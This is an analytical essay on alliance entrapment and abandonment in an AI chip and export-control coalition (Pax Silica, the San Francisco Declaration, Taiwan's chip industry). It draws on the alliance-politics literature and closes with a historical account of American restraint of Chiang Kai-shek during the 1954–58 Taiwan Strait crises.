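# Alliance entrapment and escalation risk in AI competition between coalitions

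## Entrapment, abandonment and the ties within AI coalitions

Alliance entrapment occurs when a state is drawn into a conflict over an ally's interests that it shares only in part or not at all. Abandonment, its opposite, occurs when an ally fails to give the support that it promised or that its partner expected. Scholars of international relations developed both ideas for military alliances. Since about 2022, the ideas have also mattered to a looser artificial intelligence (AI) coalition, made up of the United States and the states that join it in controlling exports of advanced chips, securing AI supply chains or building military AI. Only some of these states have a defence treaty with the United States.

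An export rule could bring the Netherlands into a confrontation over Taiwan, even though the Dutch government has never promised to defend the island. The Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that etch the circuits of the most advanced chips. Suppose that China blockaded Taiwan and Washington asked the Dutch government to stop ASML's engineers from servicing machines in Chinese factories. If the Dutch agreed, Beijing could retaliate by withholding gallium and germanium, minerals that chipmakers need and that, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026), come almost exclusively from Chinese companies. If the Dutch refused, Washington might later be less willing to help them against Russia.

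### Snyder's alliance security dilemma

In the ordinary security dilemma, a state arms itself to be safe, its neighbour feels threatened and arms too, and both end up less secure. In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), the political scientist Glenn Snyder described a similar dilemma inside alliances. No treaty makes help certain, because each ally decides whether to fight only when war comes. A state that fears abandonment can try to secure its ally's loyalty by strengthening its own commitment with public pledges, troops on the ally's soil or joint war plans. This raises the risk of entrapment, because an ally that is sure of support has less reason to compromise with its enemy, and the state has lost its best means of restraining that ally, the threat to stay out. Hedging lowers the risk but makes the ally doubt that help will come, and an ally in doubt may seek terms with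 the enemy or look for another protector.

The state faces a separate choice between firmness and conciliation towards its adversary. The adversary also watches the state's dealings with its allies, so a promise meant for an ally affects how the adversary behaves. Combining the two relationships gives four risks.

| | Risk from the ally | Risk from the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm commitment** | Entrapment: the ally takes a harder line and pulls the state into its quarrel | Provocation: the adversary feels encircled, and arms or acts early |
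| **Weak commitment** | Abandonment: the ally loses faith, and withholds its own support or changes sides | Emboldenment: the adversary doubts that help will come, and presses or attacks |

Snyder argued that the balance between the risks of abandonment and entrapment depends mainly on how much a state needs the alliance. A state that needs it more fears abandonment more, and will accept a higher risk of entrapment to prevent it. Explicit promises, shared interests and an ally's past conduct also matter. In the AI coalition, dependence is mutual. Japan and the Netherlands rely on American arms for their defence, while the United States cannot make the most advanced chips without Dutch machines. A small member may therefore have more room to refuse than its military strength alone would give it.

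Snyder thought the dilemma more severe among several great powers, as in Europe between 1904 and 1914, than between two, as in the Cold War. An ally can change sides when there are several powers, but when there are only two, each has its own reasons to keep its allies from falling under the other's control, so abandonment is unlikely. He thought this was why NATO's members could quarrel as freely as they did in the early 1980s. Competition over AI has two leading powers, which suggests the milder form. That holds only if Washington would not trade away a partner's interests in a bargain with Beijing, and American policy towards Taiwan in 2026 gives some reason to doubt this. The historical evidence is also narrow. Snyder's later book, *Alliance politics*, examined 22 episodes of bargaining between allies from 1879 to 1914. Those allies were great powers of roughly comparable weight, unlike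 a coalition of one very large state and many small ones.

### Entanglement, moral hazard and chain-ganging

Entanglement is a broader category than entrapment, covering any case in which an alliance commitment draws a state into a conflict, whether or not its ally behaved recklessly. If China opened a war over Taiwan by firing on American bases in Japan, Japan would be entangled even if Tokyo and Washington had both acted with care. The United States would be entrapped if it had to fight because Taipei, counting on American protection, had declared independence.

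The recklessness in the second case is called moral hazard, a term from insurance, where people who have cover take more risks. In alliances, it means that a protected state provokes its enemies or neglects its own defences. *Who is an ally, and why does it matter?* (Armbruster and Friedman, 2022) argues that the danger is greatest with "quasi-allies", states that Washington arms and supports without any duty to defend them. Its publisher, Defense Priorities, is a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy. The paper suggests that a belief in American rescue might explain why Taiwan has been slow to raise military spending as a share of its economy since the 1990s. This is a loose inference, because domestic politics or a milder view of the threat could have had the same effect.

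Their account of how a state gets entangled without a treaty is more useful for AI coalitions. Officials tie their country to another's security through words and deeds that stop short of a promise. Later leaders then treat the tie as a reason to do more, because the public has come to see the partner as an ally or because they fear for their country's credibility. This process has limits. In 2022 the United States gave Ukraine more than $60 billion in aid, along with intelligence, but refused to send its own forces to fight.

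Chain-ganging is the pulling of allies into a war one after another because each believes that it cannot survive its ally's defeat and so has to follow wherever the ally goes. July 1914 is the standard example. Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia with German backing, Russia mobilised on Serbia's behalf, Germany declared war on Russia and then on Russia's ally France, and Britain came in when German troops crossed into Belgium. But German leaders gave Vienna a free hand knowing that a general war might follow, which looks more like a choice than like being dragged in. Some historians also hold that a plain British warning early in the crisis might have stopped them, in which case Britain's vague commitment was partly to blame. Huang, in a University of Chicago thesis on alliances and deterrence, describes a clearer failure of that sort before the Second World War, when Berlin concluded from a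 patchwork of half-promises that nobody would effectively intervene.

### What binds the members

Defence treaties are the strongest legal ties within AI coalitions. Armbruster and Friedman count seven that the United States still has in force, including NATO (1949), the pacts with the Philippines and with Australia and New Zealand (both 1951), and those with South Korea (1953) and Japan (1960). Each government still decides what help to send, and the treaties cover different areas. NATO's mutual defence clause covers Europe, North America and the North Atlantic, so an attack on Guam or on American ships off Taiwan would not trigger it. The treaty with Japan covers attacks on territory under Japanese administration, including the American bases there. The South Korean treaty covers territory that either party administers in the Pacific area. The Australian and Philippine treaties also cover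 attacks on a party's armed forces, ships or aircraft in the Pacific. Chinese fire on an American destroyer there could therefore oblige Australia and the Philippines to act in some way, though neither has a treaty with Taiwan.

Taiwan lost its American defence treaty after Washington recognised Beijing in 1979. The Taiwan Relations Act, passed that year, commits the United States to supplying the arms the island needs for self-defence, but not to fighting for it. Successive presidents have kept to "strategic ambiguity", neither promising to defend Taiwan nor ruling it out. The policy aims for a middle position between the strong and weak commitments in Snyder's table. Taipei should be less willing to declare independence if it cannot count on American help, and the chance that the United States would intervene should deter Beijing from attacking.

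Chip controls rest on national law, and no treaty joins them. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make them. It also claimed authority over some goods made abroad with American technology, so foreign companies had to comply even if their own governments disagreed. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same that September for some of ASML's older but still advanced machines. The Dutch had already withheld the most advanced ones from China. Neither government named China in its rules, and either can change them without breaking a promise to an ally. Washington has changed its own rules. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chip to China.

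The closest thing the coalition has to a founding document is the Pax Silica Declaration, which the US State Department produced in December 2025. The seven initial signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The declaration had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by ITIF, a Washington technology think tank. India, the Netherlands, the Philippines, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had joined by April, and the European Commission signed for the European Union in June, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Taiwan endorsed the principles in a joint statement with the United States in January 2026 but did not sign the declaration.

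The Pax Silica text, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published with its *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), commits its signatories to very little. It is a series of beliefs and intentions in which governments "encourage" joint projects, "understand the importance" of cooperating to enforce their separate technology policies, and intend to take complementary actions "as appropriate". It does not mention military help, and it contains no penalty for backing out and no procedure for settling disputes. Bean defends the initiative in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* but acknowledges that critics have called it non-binding and unfocused.

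A smaller group went somewhat further on 15 November 2026 with the San Francisco Declaration, on protecting AI technology and infrastructure. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists the ten signatories: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They proposed five working groups, including one on technology security and resilience, but *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) notes that they left open how to carry out the commitments. The declaration brought no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). Only four of Washington's nine partners have a defence treaty with it. The Netherlands and Taiwan, whose companies make the machines and the chips that the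 AI supply chain depends on, did not sign.

The group still looks threatening from Beijing despite its weak wording. Although the signatories did not name China, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called them an "exclusive small circle" intent on blockading the AI supply chain. Members may therefore take on some of the risk of provocation that comes with a firm commitment without getting any of the protection.

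Joint military AI projects also add no duty to fight. AUKUS, the 2021 partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, is best known for its nuclear-powered submarine plan, but it also covers AI and autonomous systems. In a 2023 trial in Britain, the three countries ran AI-equipped drones and ground vehicles as one swarm to find and track military targets. In 2025, NATO bought the Maven Smart System, an AI platform for intelligence and targeting, from the American company Palantir. Such projects can make it harder in practice to stay out of a partner's war, because a government whose sensors feed the partner's targeting may already be contributing before its parliament has debated the war.

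### The American commitment to Taiwan since May 2026

Washington has not announced any change in its position on Taiwan since Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, but it has held back weapons. Xi warned at the meeting that the two countries could "come into conflict" if Washington handled Taiwan badly, according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026). A $14 billion package of missiles, air defences and anti-drone weapons, which Congress had approved in January, was then waiting for Trump's signature. He has described it as a possible "negotiating chip" with Beijing. In early June he was still only "looking at" the sale, according to the Taipei Times' *Washington still considering arms sale, Trump says* (2026). It would be the largest American arms sale to Taiwan, exceeding the $11 billion sale that Washington cleared in December 2025. In September,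 according to *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026), Beijing was believed to have threatened to cancel Xi's visit to Washington if Trump approved the package.

The visit went ahead on 24 September, and Xi used it to urge Trump to "oppose" Taiwanese independence, where Washington's usual formula was that it does "not support" it. In Gan and Jiang (2026), *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare call*, Jennifer Welch, a former National Security Council official, said that China would use such a change to undermine Taiwan's confidence in American support. Trump does not seem to have agreed. Prokerala's *Taiwan presses Trump on $14 billion arms deal* (2026) reports that Alexander Yui, Taiwan's representative in Washington, said afterwards that the Americans had made clear their position was the same. The arms package was still unsigned when the leaders met again in Shenzhen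 on 19 November. Trump repeated the older formula there, according to the Chinese state agency's account in Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). He, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration that day, and the text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) contains nothing about Taiwan.

The formal American commitment to Taiwan is therefore unchanged, but the practical one looks weaker. Yui argues that the weapons would prevent a war, while Beijing treats them as a cause of one. Taiwan's influence on American policy may come more from its chip factories than from diplomatic wording. The Stimson Center notes that about 90% of the most advanced logic chips come from the island. This gives Washington a reason to protect Taiwan that no summit can remove. That reason could weaken if chip production moves to the United States, where the Trump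 administration wants domestic plants to meet 40% of demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term. Taiwanese officials have called a shift on that scale impossible, and by the spring of 2026 the chipmaker TSMC had one of its six planned Arizona plants running.

### Three routes to a wider conflict

An AI coalition could widen a conflict by drawing in an ally. A member that enforces controls, hosts forces or shares targeting data may be unable to stay out when a partner fights, or the adversary may stop treating it as neutral. Hosting a server or an airbase can involve a state more quickly than a treaty clause, so the legal strength of a tie is a poor guide to this risk.

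The coalition could also provoke its rival into acting early. If Chinese leaders came to believe that chip controls and allied military AI would leave them permanently behind, they might prefer to fight while they still had a chance. This is the logic of preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Loosening the coalition would not reliably prevent war, because a rival that sees its opponents divided may expect to win easily and attack.

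Finally, a crisis that starts with one member can spread to the rest through retaliation, cyberattacks or the supply chain, even without triggering a treaty. When the war in Iran forced Qatar to halt helium production in early 2026, chipmakers far from the Gulf lost access to a third of the world's supply of a gas their factories cannot run without.

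## Do alliances drag states into unwanted wars?

Much recent scholarship holds that alliances have rarely been the main reason the United States went to war. But the exceptions include Vietnam, where about 58,000 Americans died. Most of the research also concerns formal defence treaties, while some of the AI coalition's most important ties are not treaties.

### Beckley's five cases

The best-known count is in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (Beckley 2015). Beckley examined how far formal alliance commitments drove American involvement in every US military conflict since 1948, the year he gives for the country's first peacetime alliance. He counted a conflict as entanglement only if the United States fought to uphold such a commitment. Fighting beside an ally did not qualify if the United States had its own reasons to be there.

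The United States had more than 60 formal allies over the 65 years Beckley studied, and he found five "ostensible" cases: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo in the 1990s. He doubted even these, because in each he saw other important motives, careful limits on American support, allies who urged restraint, or American success in keeping both sides from escalating. He also found at least four cases in which allies kept the United States from escalating, and another seven in which the United States broke a commitment or kept an ally from attacking.

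Beckley gives several reasons why entanglement is rare. American officials write loopholes into treaties and sometimes break promises that have become too burdensome. The United States also has many allies, whose demands tend to offset each other. If one wants American forces sent to its own quarrel, others will object to losing them. A clear commitment can also prevent a crisis by deterring the enemy and giving Washington influence over its ally.

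Beckley blames American overreach on what the political scientist Richard Betts calls "self-entrapment", in which American leaders define the national interest too broadly, exaggerate threats and underestimate the cost of intervening. In many of the wars Beckley studied, the United States pressed for action and talked reluctant allies into joining.

### The problem of Vietnam

A count of episodes gives Vietnam the same weight as Bosnia. The political scientist Dan Drezner, quoted in The American Conservative's *Entangling and Enabling Alliances*, remarked that a finding which holds "except for Vietnam" has "a pretty big exception". The objection is fair because a government deciding whether to protect another country needs to know how bad the worst case could be as well as how often things go wrong. Once severity is considered, a record of four minor episodes and one disastrous war in 65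 years looks poor.

Beckley's coding is also open to question. Almost every war has several causes, so a researcher who discounts a case whenever he finds another important motive will find very few cases of entrapment. A better test is whether the United States would have stayed out if it had never made the commitment. Nobody can be sure about Vietnam, because American leaders wanted to stop communism in South-East Asia regardless of any commitment, but also believed that allies elsewhere would stop trusting them if Saigon fell.

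Beckley can reply that this second fear was self-entrapment, since no ally forced it on Washington. The disagreement is then about where interests come from. If American leaders would have cared about a place anyway, the alliance had little effect. But years of joint planning, visits and speeches may have led them to care about it. If so, the shared interest that Beckley treats as an alternative to entanglement is partly a product of the alliance.

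### Reputation and borrowed interests

Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2021) allowed for this possibility in *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*, a later review for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They reviewed existing empirical research rather than coding a new set of conflicts, and they included informal partnerships as well as treaties. They concluded that entanglement had contributed to American involvement in the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya and in two Taiwan Strait crises that stopped short of war, though it was never the only cause.

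Alliances can draw states into unwanted wars through two mechanisms. One is concern for reputation. Leaders fight for a place of little value to them because they think that allies and enemies elsewhere are watching. For example, according to The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict*, leaders in Washington feared during the 1958 crises over Taiwan and Lebanon that failing their allies would encourage adversaries and demoralise other partners. This reasoning can make any small commitment look as important as the largest one.

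In the other mechanism, a state comes to treat its ally's interests as its own. Libya in 2011 is a plausible example. Britain and France pressed for military action against Muammar Gaddafi's government, and the United States joined them although its defence secretary, Robert Gates, said Libya was not a vital American interest. No treaty required the United States to join, and Libya had not attacked a NATO member.

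The two studies disagree about several wars, largely because they ask about different kinds of commitment.

| Conflict | Beckley's five possible cases | Cases in which Priebe and colleagues see a contribution | American defence treaty with those under threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950–53 | No | Yes | None until 1953 |
| Taiwan Strait | 1954 and 1995–96 | Two crises | Signed in December 1954, ended in 1980 |
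| Vietnam | Yes | Yes | None with South Vietnam, though a protocol to a regional treaty covered it |
| Bosnia and Kosovo, 1990s | Yes | No | None |
| Libya, 2011 | No | Yes | None |

Almost none of these disputed cases involved the defence of a full treaty ally. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Reconsidering the U.S. Record on Its Alliances* (2021), Mira Rapp-Hooper also found in *Shields of the Republic* (2020) that the United States had become entangled in many conflicts since 1945, but nearly always beside countries to which it had made no formal promise.

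Entrapment in the narrow sense seems even rarer. Priebe and colleagues found that scholars had not identified any war in which an American commitment emboldened a partner to take risks and the United States then fought for it. They also called for more research on how common and important entanglement is, so their list of five conflicts is an interpretation of unsettled research.

### Treaties written to prevent entrapment

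Tongfi Kim argues in *Why alliances entangle but seldom entrap states* (2011) that entrapment is rare because governments anticipate the risk when they write treaties. They limit the *casus foederis*, the conditions under which a member must go to war for its ally. A treaty may apply only if the ally did not start the fight, or only to certain territory, as NATO's does.

In 2020, Russia used a limit in its treaty with Armenia to stay out of a war that Armenia was losing to Azerbaijan. The treaty covered only Armenia's own territory, and the fighting was in Nagorno-Karabakh. Such limits may also prevent conflicts, since an ally that knows it would have to fight alone has a reason to be careful. Priebe and colleagues note that states in conditional alliances have generally been less likely to start conflicts. The United States has also used military and economic aid to restrain its partners,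 with mixed results.

A loophole is only useful if leaders are willing to use it. *Dangerous allies?* (Banka 2025) cites a survey experiment by Justwan and Berejikian on how Americans would react if South Korea provoked a crisis. Provocation reduced support for some operations, including cruise missile and nuclear strikes, but most respondents still wanted to defend South Korea. A president who stayed out because Seoul had fired first might be legally justified but still suffer politically at home.

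Informal partnerships have no such clauses. Onea (2024), in *How to entrap your protector*, argues that researchers have missed entrapment because they looked for it among formal alliances, where it is least likely. A government that arms and advises a partner without a treaty can stop at any time, but no agreement sets a point at which it must, so its commitment can grow step by step. Onea expects a weak state to draw in a strong one when their tie is informal and the strong state cannot let a rival take what the weak one controls.

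His example is Britain before the Crimean War. In 1853 Russia demanded what amounted to a protectorate over the Ottoman Empire and occupied two of its Danubian provinces. The British cabinet told parliament that this was no reason for war. It would have fought for the straits at Istanbul, but Russia took care not to threaten them. The Ottomans waited for months while the great powers mediated, then declared war on Russia, although they expected to lose if they fought alone. Britain moved its fleet up to Istanbul, further than it had gone in any earlier crisis with Russia. Russia then destroyed an Ottoman squadron at Sinope. The British press treated this as a national disgrace, and the cabinet, which had called war "the greatest of all calamities", entered the conflict. Britain signed an alliance with the Ottomans only after it had intervened.

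This is a careful account of one case, and Onea accepts that one case cannot show how common the pattern is. He suggests that it may have affected nearly every major American military involvement since 1945, but he presents these as cases to test. Some look unlikely to fit. In 1990, for example, the United States had no treaty with Kuwait and had strong reasons of its own to keep Iraq from controlling more of the Gulf's oil.

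### Do defence pacts deter attack?

Alliances that sometimes draw states into wars could still be worth having if they prevent more wars than they spread. Researchers have tested this on nearly two centuries of data. Most compare a list of alliance treaties maintained by the political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds with records of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another.

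Leeds reported in 2003 that states with defence pacts were less likely to become targets of militarized disputes, and she and Jesse Johnson later found strong evidence for the same effect. A pact makes an attack riskier because the attacker may have to fight two states instead of one. If the pact is public, the ally would also damage its reputation by failing to honour it. In a 2024 explainer for Good Authority, a political science website, Leeds writes that the evidence for pacts making their members more aggressive is "at best mixed". Allies can refuse to back unreasonable demands, which gives them some control over their partners. She also accepts that if war does break out, it is more likely to spread to the other members.

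Michael Kenwick, John Vasquez and Matthew Powers challenged the deterrence finding in 2015. They favoured the "steps to war" theory, in which a new alliance alarms its rivals, who respond in ways that make war more likely. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?*, they examined all defensive alliances formed between 1816 and 2000. Before 1945, new alliances were associated with more disputes and more wars. After 1945, they were associated with fewer new disputes, but wars were no less likely. The later period is the better guide to the present, although wars between states have been so rare since 1945 that a real effect on them would be hard to detect.

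In their reply, *Theory, data, and deterrence*, Leeds and Johnson (2017) reran the analysis and found that the deterrent effect survived many of their critics' changes. They thought the one change that altered the result might suit a test of the steps-to-war theory but not a test of deterrence. The two theories also conflict less than they seem to, since a new pact could alarm a rival in the short run and still make an attack on the pact's members less attractive for decades.

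Results also depend on which pacts a researcher counts. Johnson and Leeds left out secret treaties, which cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about them, and treaties that would not apply against the challenger. In one-sided treaties, they counted only the members that could expect help. Without these refinements, the deterrent effect can disappear. In *Alliances and War*, a textbook chapter, the political scientist Miles Williams used pairs of states in each year from 1816 to 2014 to test whether one state was less likely to start a confrontation if the other had any defensive ally. He found no significant relationship in either direction, and suspects that his measure was too blunt. It would count Dutch membership of NATO as protection even against a country that the treaty does not cover.

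A pact may also deter some rivals and provoke others. *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* combines a formal model with a reanalysis of data from both sides of the debate. The results suggest that alliances provoke only when the opposing states have no recent history of conflict or alliances, and deter when they have one. This may be because a pact against an old adversary reveals no new hostility, while a pact against a state that had not expected hostility does.

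### The wars that did not happen

All of this research faces a selection problem, because when a treaty stops an attack, there is no event to record. Beckley acknowledges that he could not count the crises that alliances prevented, since he studied only military conflicts. Studying only conflicts also leaves out any occasion on which an ally's recklessness nearly caused a war.

States that expect trouble try hardest to find allies, which can make pacts appear dangerous even when they work. Suppose that 20 of 100 states have a hostile neighbour and a 10% chance of being attacked each year, while the other 80 have a 1% chance. Fifteen of the threatened states and five of the safe ones sign defence pacts, and each pact halves the risk. States with pacts will still be attacked about two and a half times as often as states without them (3.9% against 1.6% a year). Kenwick and his colleagues tried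 to correct for this difference in prior risk but acknowledged that they had not fully done so, and so could not show that alliances cause conflict.

Past alliances may understate the risk of entrapment because leaders choose their partners. Benson and Ramsay (2013) point out, in a game-theoretic study of moral hazard, that leaders who fear an aggressive ally may join only if they can pick a safe partner or design the terms. The alliances that exist are then the ones that looked safe when they formed. Few cases of entrapment among them would show that governments choose well, not that a new commitment to a riskier partner would be harmless. States also tend to ally with countries they already agree with, so it is hard to tell whether they later fought together because of the treaty or because they wanted the same thing.

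Attackers also choose their targets, and they usually prefer a state whose partners seem unlikely to defend it, so the wars that occur provide more evidence about doubtful commitments than about firm ones. This may partly explain why informal partners appear so often in the record of American entanglement. Washington may also have refused treaties to some of them because it already thought they were likely to end up in a war.

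### Junior allies, Taiwan and technology coalitions

Beckley's finding is reassuring for the United States but less so for its allies. If Washington was often the one pressing for war, its smaller allies were at risk of fighting for someone else's interests. Onea calls this "reverse entrapment" and gives the Kosovo intervention as an example. A junior ally may go along because it wants a reward or fears losing protection if it refuses.

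Peh, Park and Paik (2026), in *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma*, argue that weaker allies face high risks of both entrapment and abandonment and have fewer ways to escape either. They cite Kim's work on Japan in the late 1950s. American bases there could have made Japan a target in a war with the Soviet Union or China, but its treaty gave it no way to influence American decisions. Weaker allies still have some options. Japan helped pay for the 1991 Gulf War but sent no combat troops, and Norway scaled back its part in the Libya campaign while staying in the coalition. During three nuclear crises between the United States and North Korea, South Korea tried to restrain Washington through consultation, appeals to other countries and offers to the North.

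Many experts in allied countries expect to keep their contributions limited in this way. For *Fit for Purpose?*, Preble, Grieco and Ashford surveyed foreign policy specialists in 24 allied countries, Israel and Taiwan in 2025. Only 19% expected their country to take part in direct combat, and 24% expected it to let the United States launch lethal strikes from its bases. In the Indo-Pacific, just 11% chose regional military operations as their country's likely contribution to a regional conflict. Philippine officials told the researchers that American use of bases there in a war over Taiwan was far from assured. The sample was not representative, and people may answer differently once a war has begun, but the results suggest that Washington could overestimate how much help its allies have agreed to give.

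The statistical evidence applies poorly to Taiwan, which has no alliance treaty to include in the data. But Taiwan meets Onea's two conditions for drawing in a protector: American support has no defined end point, and the United States would lose a great deal if China gained the island's chip industry. Onea also points to Kinmen and Mazu, small islands near the Chinese coast that Taiwan holds. The United States presumably does not intend to fight for them, but might find it hard to stay out if Taiwan did.

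Deliberate entrapment would still be a desperate strategy for Taiwan, because the fighting would take place on its territory. Banka found that this kind of unequal exposure made the Baltic states cautious. Critics had accused Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania of provoking Russia under American protection, but in the crises he examined their governments avoided escalation. He also found that the American burden in the region had grown well beyond what Washington expected when the three states joined NATO. The United States could likewise become steadily more involved with Taiwan even if Taipei did nothing reckless.

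There is hardly any direct evidence on technology coalitions. The nearest thing in the datasets is the defence cooperation agreement, in which two countries agree to cooperate on matters such as joint research, arms sales and exercises, with no duty to fight. Governments have signed more than 2,000 of these since 1980. Williams reports that research by Brandon Kinne found that they predicted peaceful relations between the signatories. We can infer little from this about how a third country reacts to being shut out.

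Chip controls differ even from these agreements, because they are meant to hold back a particular state. If the finding about provocation carries over, they might provoke China most when imposed by countries with which it had no serious quarrel, such as the Netherlands. This is speculative, since an export rule does not commit anyone to provide military help. China would also most likely respond economically, and records of militarised disputes would not include a ban on mineral sales to the Dutch.

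## How Washington restrained Taipei in the 1950s

In 1954–55 and again in 1958, the United States came close to war with China over small islands held by its ally Taiwan. Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, wanted a wider war, but Washington did not. Scholars disagree about whether to count these crises as entanglement, but the documents show in unusual detail how a patron tries to control a client. American officials kept the fighting limited, but they also let the islands become so important that they planned to use nuclear weapons to defend them.

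### Why Chiang wanted a wider war

Chiang's Nationalists lost the Chinese civil war in 1949 and withdrew to Taiwan, where they still claimed to be the government of all China. They also kept several island groups near the mainland, including Quemoy (now usually called Kinmen), Matsu (Mazu) and, further north, the Tachens.

Chiang's promise to return to the mainland helped hold his regime together. In November 1954 his ambassador in Washington, Wellington Koo, told American officials that Chinese people outside the mainland lived on that hope. At the same meeting, the foreign minister, George Yeh, admitted that his government could not return alone (McConaughy 1954, *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Director of the Office of Chinese Affairs*, in *Foreign Relations of the United States*). A war between the United States and China was therefore Chiang's only realistic way back.

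Chiang had the means to start a war. The defence analyst Morton Halperin, who studied the government's files for RAND and wrote *The 1958 Taiwan Straits Crisis* (1966), describes the sequence that American officials feared most. Nationalist aircraft would bomb the mainland, Communist aircraft would bomb Taiwan in return, and the United States would have to honour its promise to defend the island. Chiang could also station so many troops on the exposed islands that Washington could not accept losing them.

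### A treaty with a veto

Washington first relied on a private understanding. According to State Department records, Taipei agreed in 1953 to consult American officials before any major offensive against the mainland. Yeh said his government kept this promise when Communist artillery shelled Quemoy on 3 September 1954, waiting eight or nine hours for American consent before retaliating. He was trying to persuade the Americans that they needed no further guarantee, so he had a reason to present the episode favourably.

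Washington and Taipei signed a mutual defence treaty on 2 December 1954. Its text, in the USC US-China Institute's *Mutual Defense Treaty* (1954), required each to act against an armed attack on the other's territory in the West Pacific. For the Nationalists, "territory" meant only Taiwan and the Pescadores, unless both governments agreed to add more. An attack on Quemoy would therefore not oblige the United States to fight. Walter Robertson, the assistant secretary of state for the Far East, told Yeh and Koo that he could not prove to Congress that American security depended on the offshore islands. He also did not want to invite Beijing to take them, so the treaty's wording was meant to leave the Communists unsure whether the United States would defend them.

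This limit did not address attacks launched from Taiwan. If Nationalist forces raided the mainland, Beijing might strike back at Taiwan, inside the treaty area. Robertson insisted that the United States "must not be drawn in without its consent". He wanted a formal protocol to the treaty because a promise between military officers might not bind Chiang's successors and would not satisfy the Senate. Yeh and Koo agreed with the substance but objected to publishing it. Koo warned against letting the world see "a U.S. leash around the neck of Free China". He also complained that Taipei would have no say over American operations from Okinawa, though these could endanger Taiwan too.

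They settled on an exchange of notes, which the governments completed in December. *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in the Republic of China* (Dulles, 1954) gives the agreed draft, which made any use of force from Nationalist-controlled territory "a matter of joint agreement", except for emergency action that was clearly self-defence. The rule applied to both countries' forces, which gave Taipei an appearance of equality. The notes also barred either side from moving jointly built forces off Taiwan and the Pescadores without the other's agreement if this would seriously weaken the islands' defence. The restrictions became public after all when the notes went to the Senate with the treaty in January 1955.

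### The Tachens and a withdrawn promise

In January 1955 Chinese forces captured an island near the Tachens. Yeh told Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that his forces could not hold any of the offshore islands unaided, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, January 19, 1955* (1955). On 29 January President Eisenhower signed the Formosa Resolution, in which Congress authorised him to use force to protect Taiwan and the Pescadores. The resolution also covered "related positions and territories of that area now in friendly hands", without naming any (U.S. Congress, *Joint Resolution*, 1955).

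Eisenhower had told Congress that he would use force to defend the offshore islands only if an attack on them was recognisably part of an attack on Taiwan, or a definite preliminary to one. The Formosa Resolution left that decision to him, so Chiang could not count on American help. But it also gave the United States legal authority to join a fight that the treaty did not cover.

Washington wanted Chiang to give up the Tachens, which lay about 200 miles north of Taiwan. It offered to evacuate them and privately promised to help defend Quemoy and Matsu. Chiang had expected a public announcement and put off asking for the evacuation. The head of the US Navy warned that the Seventh Fleet could stay in position on alert for only another 24 hours, according to Hoover (1955), *Telegram From the Acting Secretary of State to the Embassy*. Chiang gave way, and by 11 February the Americans had evacuated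 14,500 civilians, 10,000 soldiers and 4,000 guerrillas, according to the Macau Daily Times. Communist troops occupied the islands three days later.

Eisenhower then hoped to persuade Chiang to leave Quemoy and Matsu voluntarily. *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State* (Hoover, 1955) records how he explained the problem at a White House meeting on 1 April. If the United States suddenly dropped its support, Nationalist morale might collapse. If it fought for the islands, it would have little help from its allies and a divided public at home. The memorandum also warns that the United States might be drawn into a fight for the islands "whether it liked it or not". To persuade Chiang, Eisenhower was willing to offer a division of Marines on Taiwan, more American aircraft and a treaty extended to other countries, such as Australia.

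Robertson and Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, went to Taipei later that month. They told Chiang that American forces would not help defend Quemoy and Matsu after all. If he withdrew from the islands, the United States would help block shipping along part of the Chinese coast. Chiang refused. *Message From the Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs* (Robertson, 1955) reports that he had pushed the evacuation of the Tachens through a hostile cabinet, relying on Eisenhower's "personal word" about Quemoy and Matsu. He now feared that pressure from allies would make the Americans back out of the new offer too.

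The withdrawn promise must have made it harder to get Chiang to leave the islands, though he had other reasons to stay, since they supported his claim to be more than the ruler of Taiwan. Washington had protected itself against entrapment by partly abandoning its ally, which made Chiang less willing to take its advice. The crisis eased in late April, when Beijing offered to negotiate, and American and Chinese ambassadors began talks in August.

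### The blockade of Quemoy in 1958

The garrisons grew over the next three years. By 1958 Quemoy, which had almost no military value of its own, held about 80,000 troops, and Halperin puts a third of Nationalist combat forces there. The notes of 1954 gave Washington grounds to object to sending so many troops away from the defense of Taiwan, but Washington did not stop the build-up.

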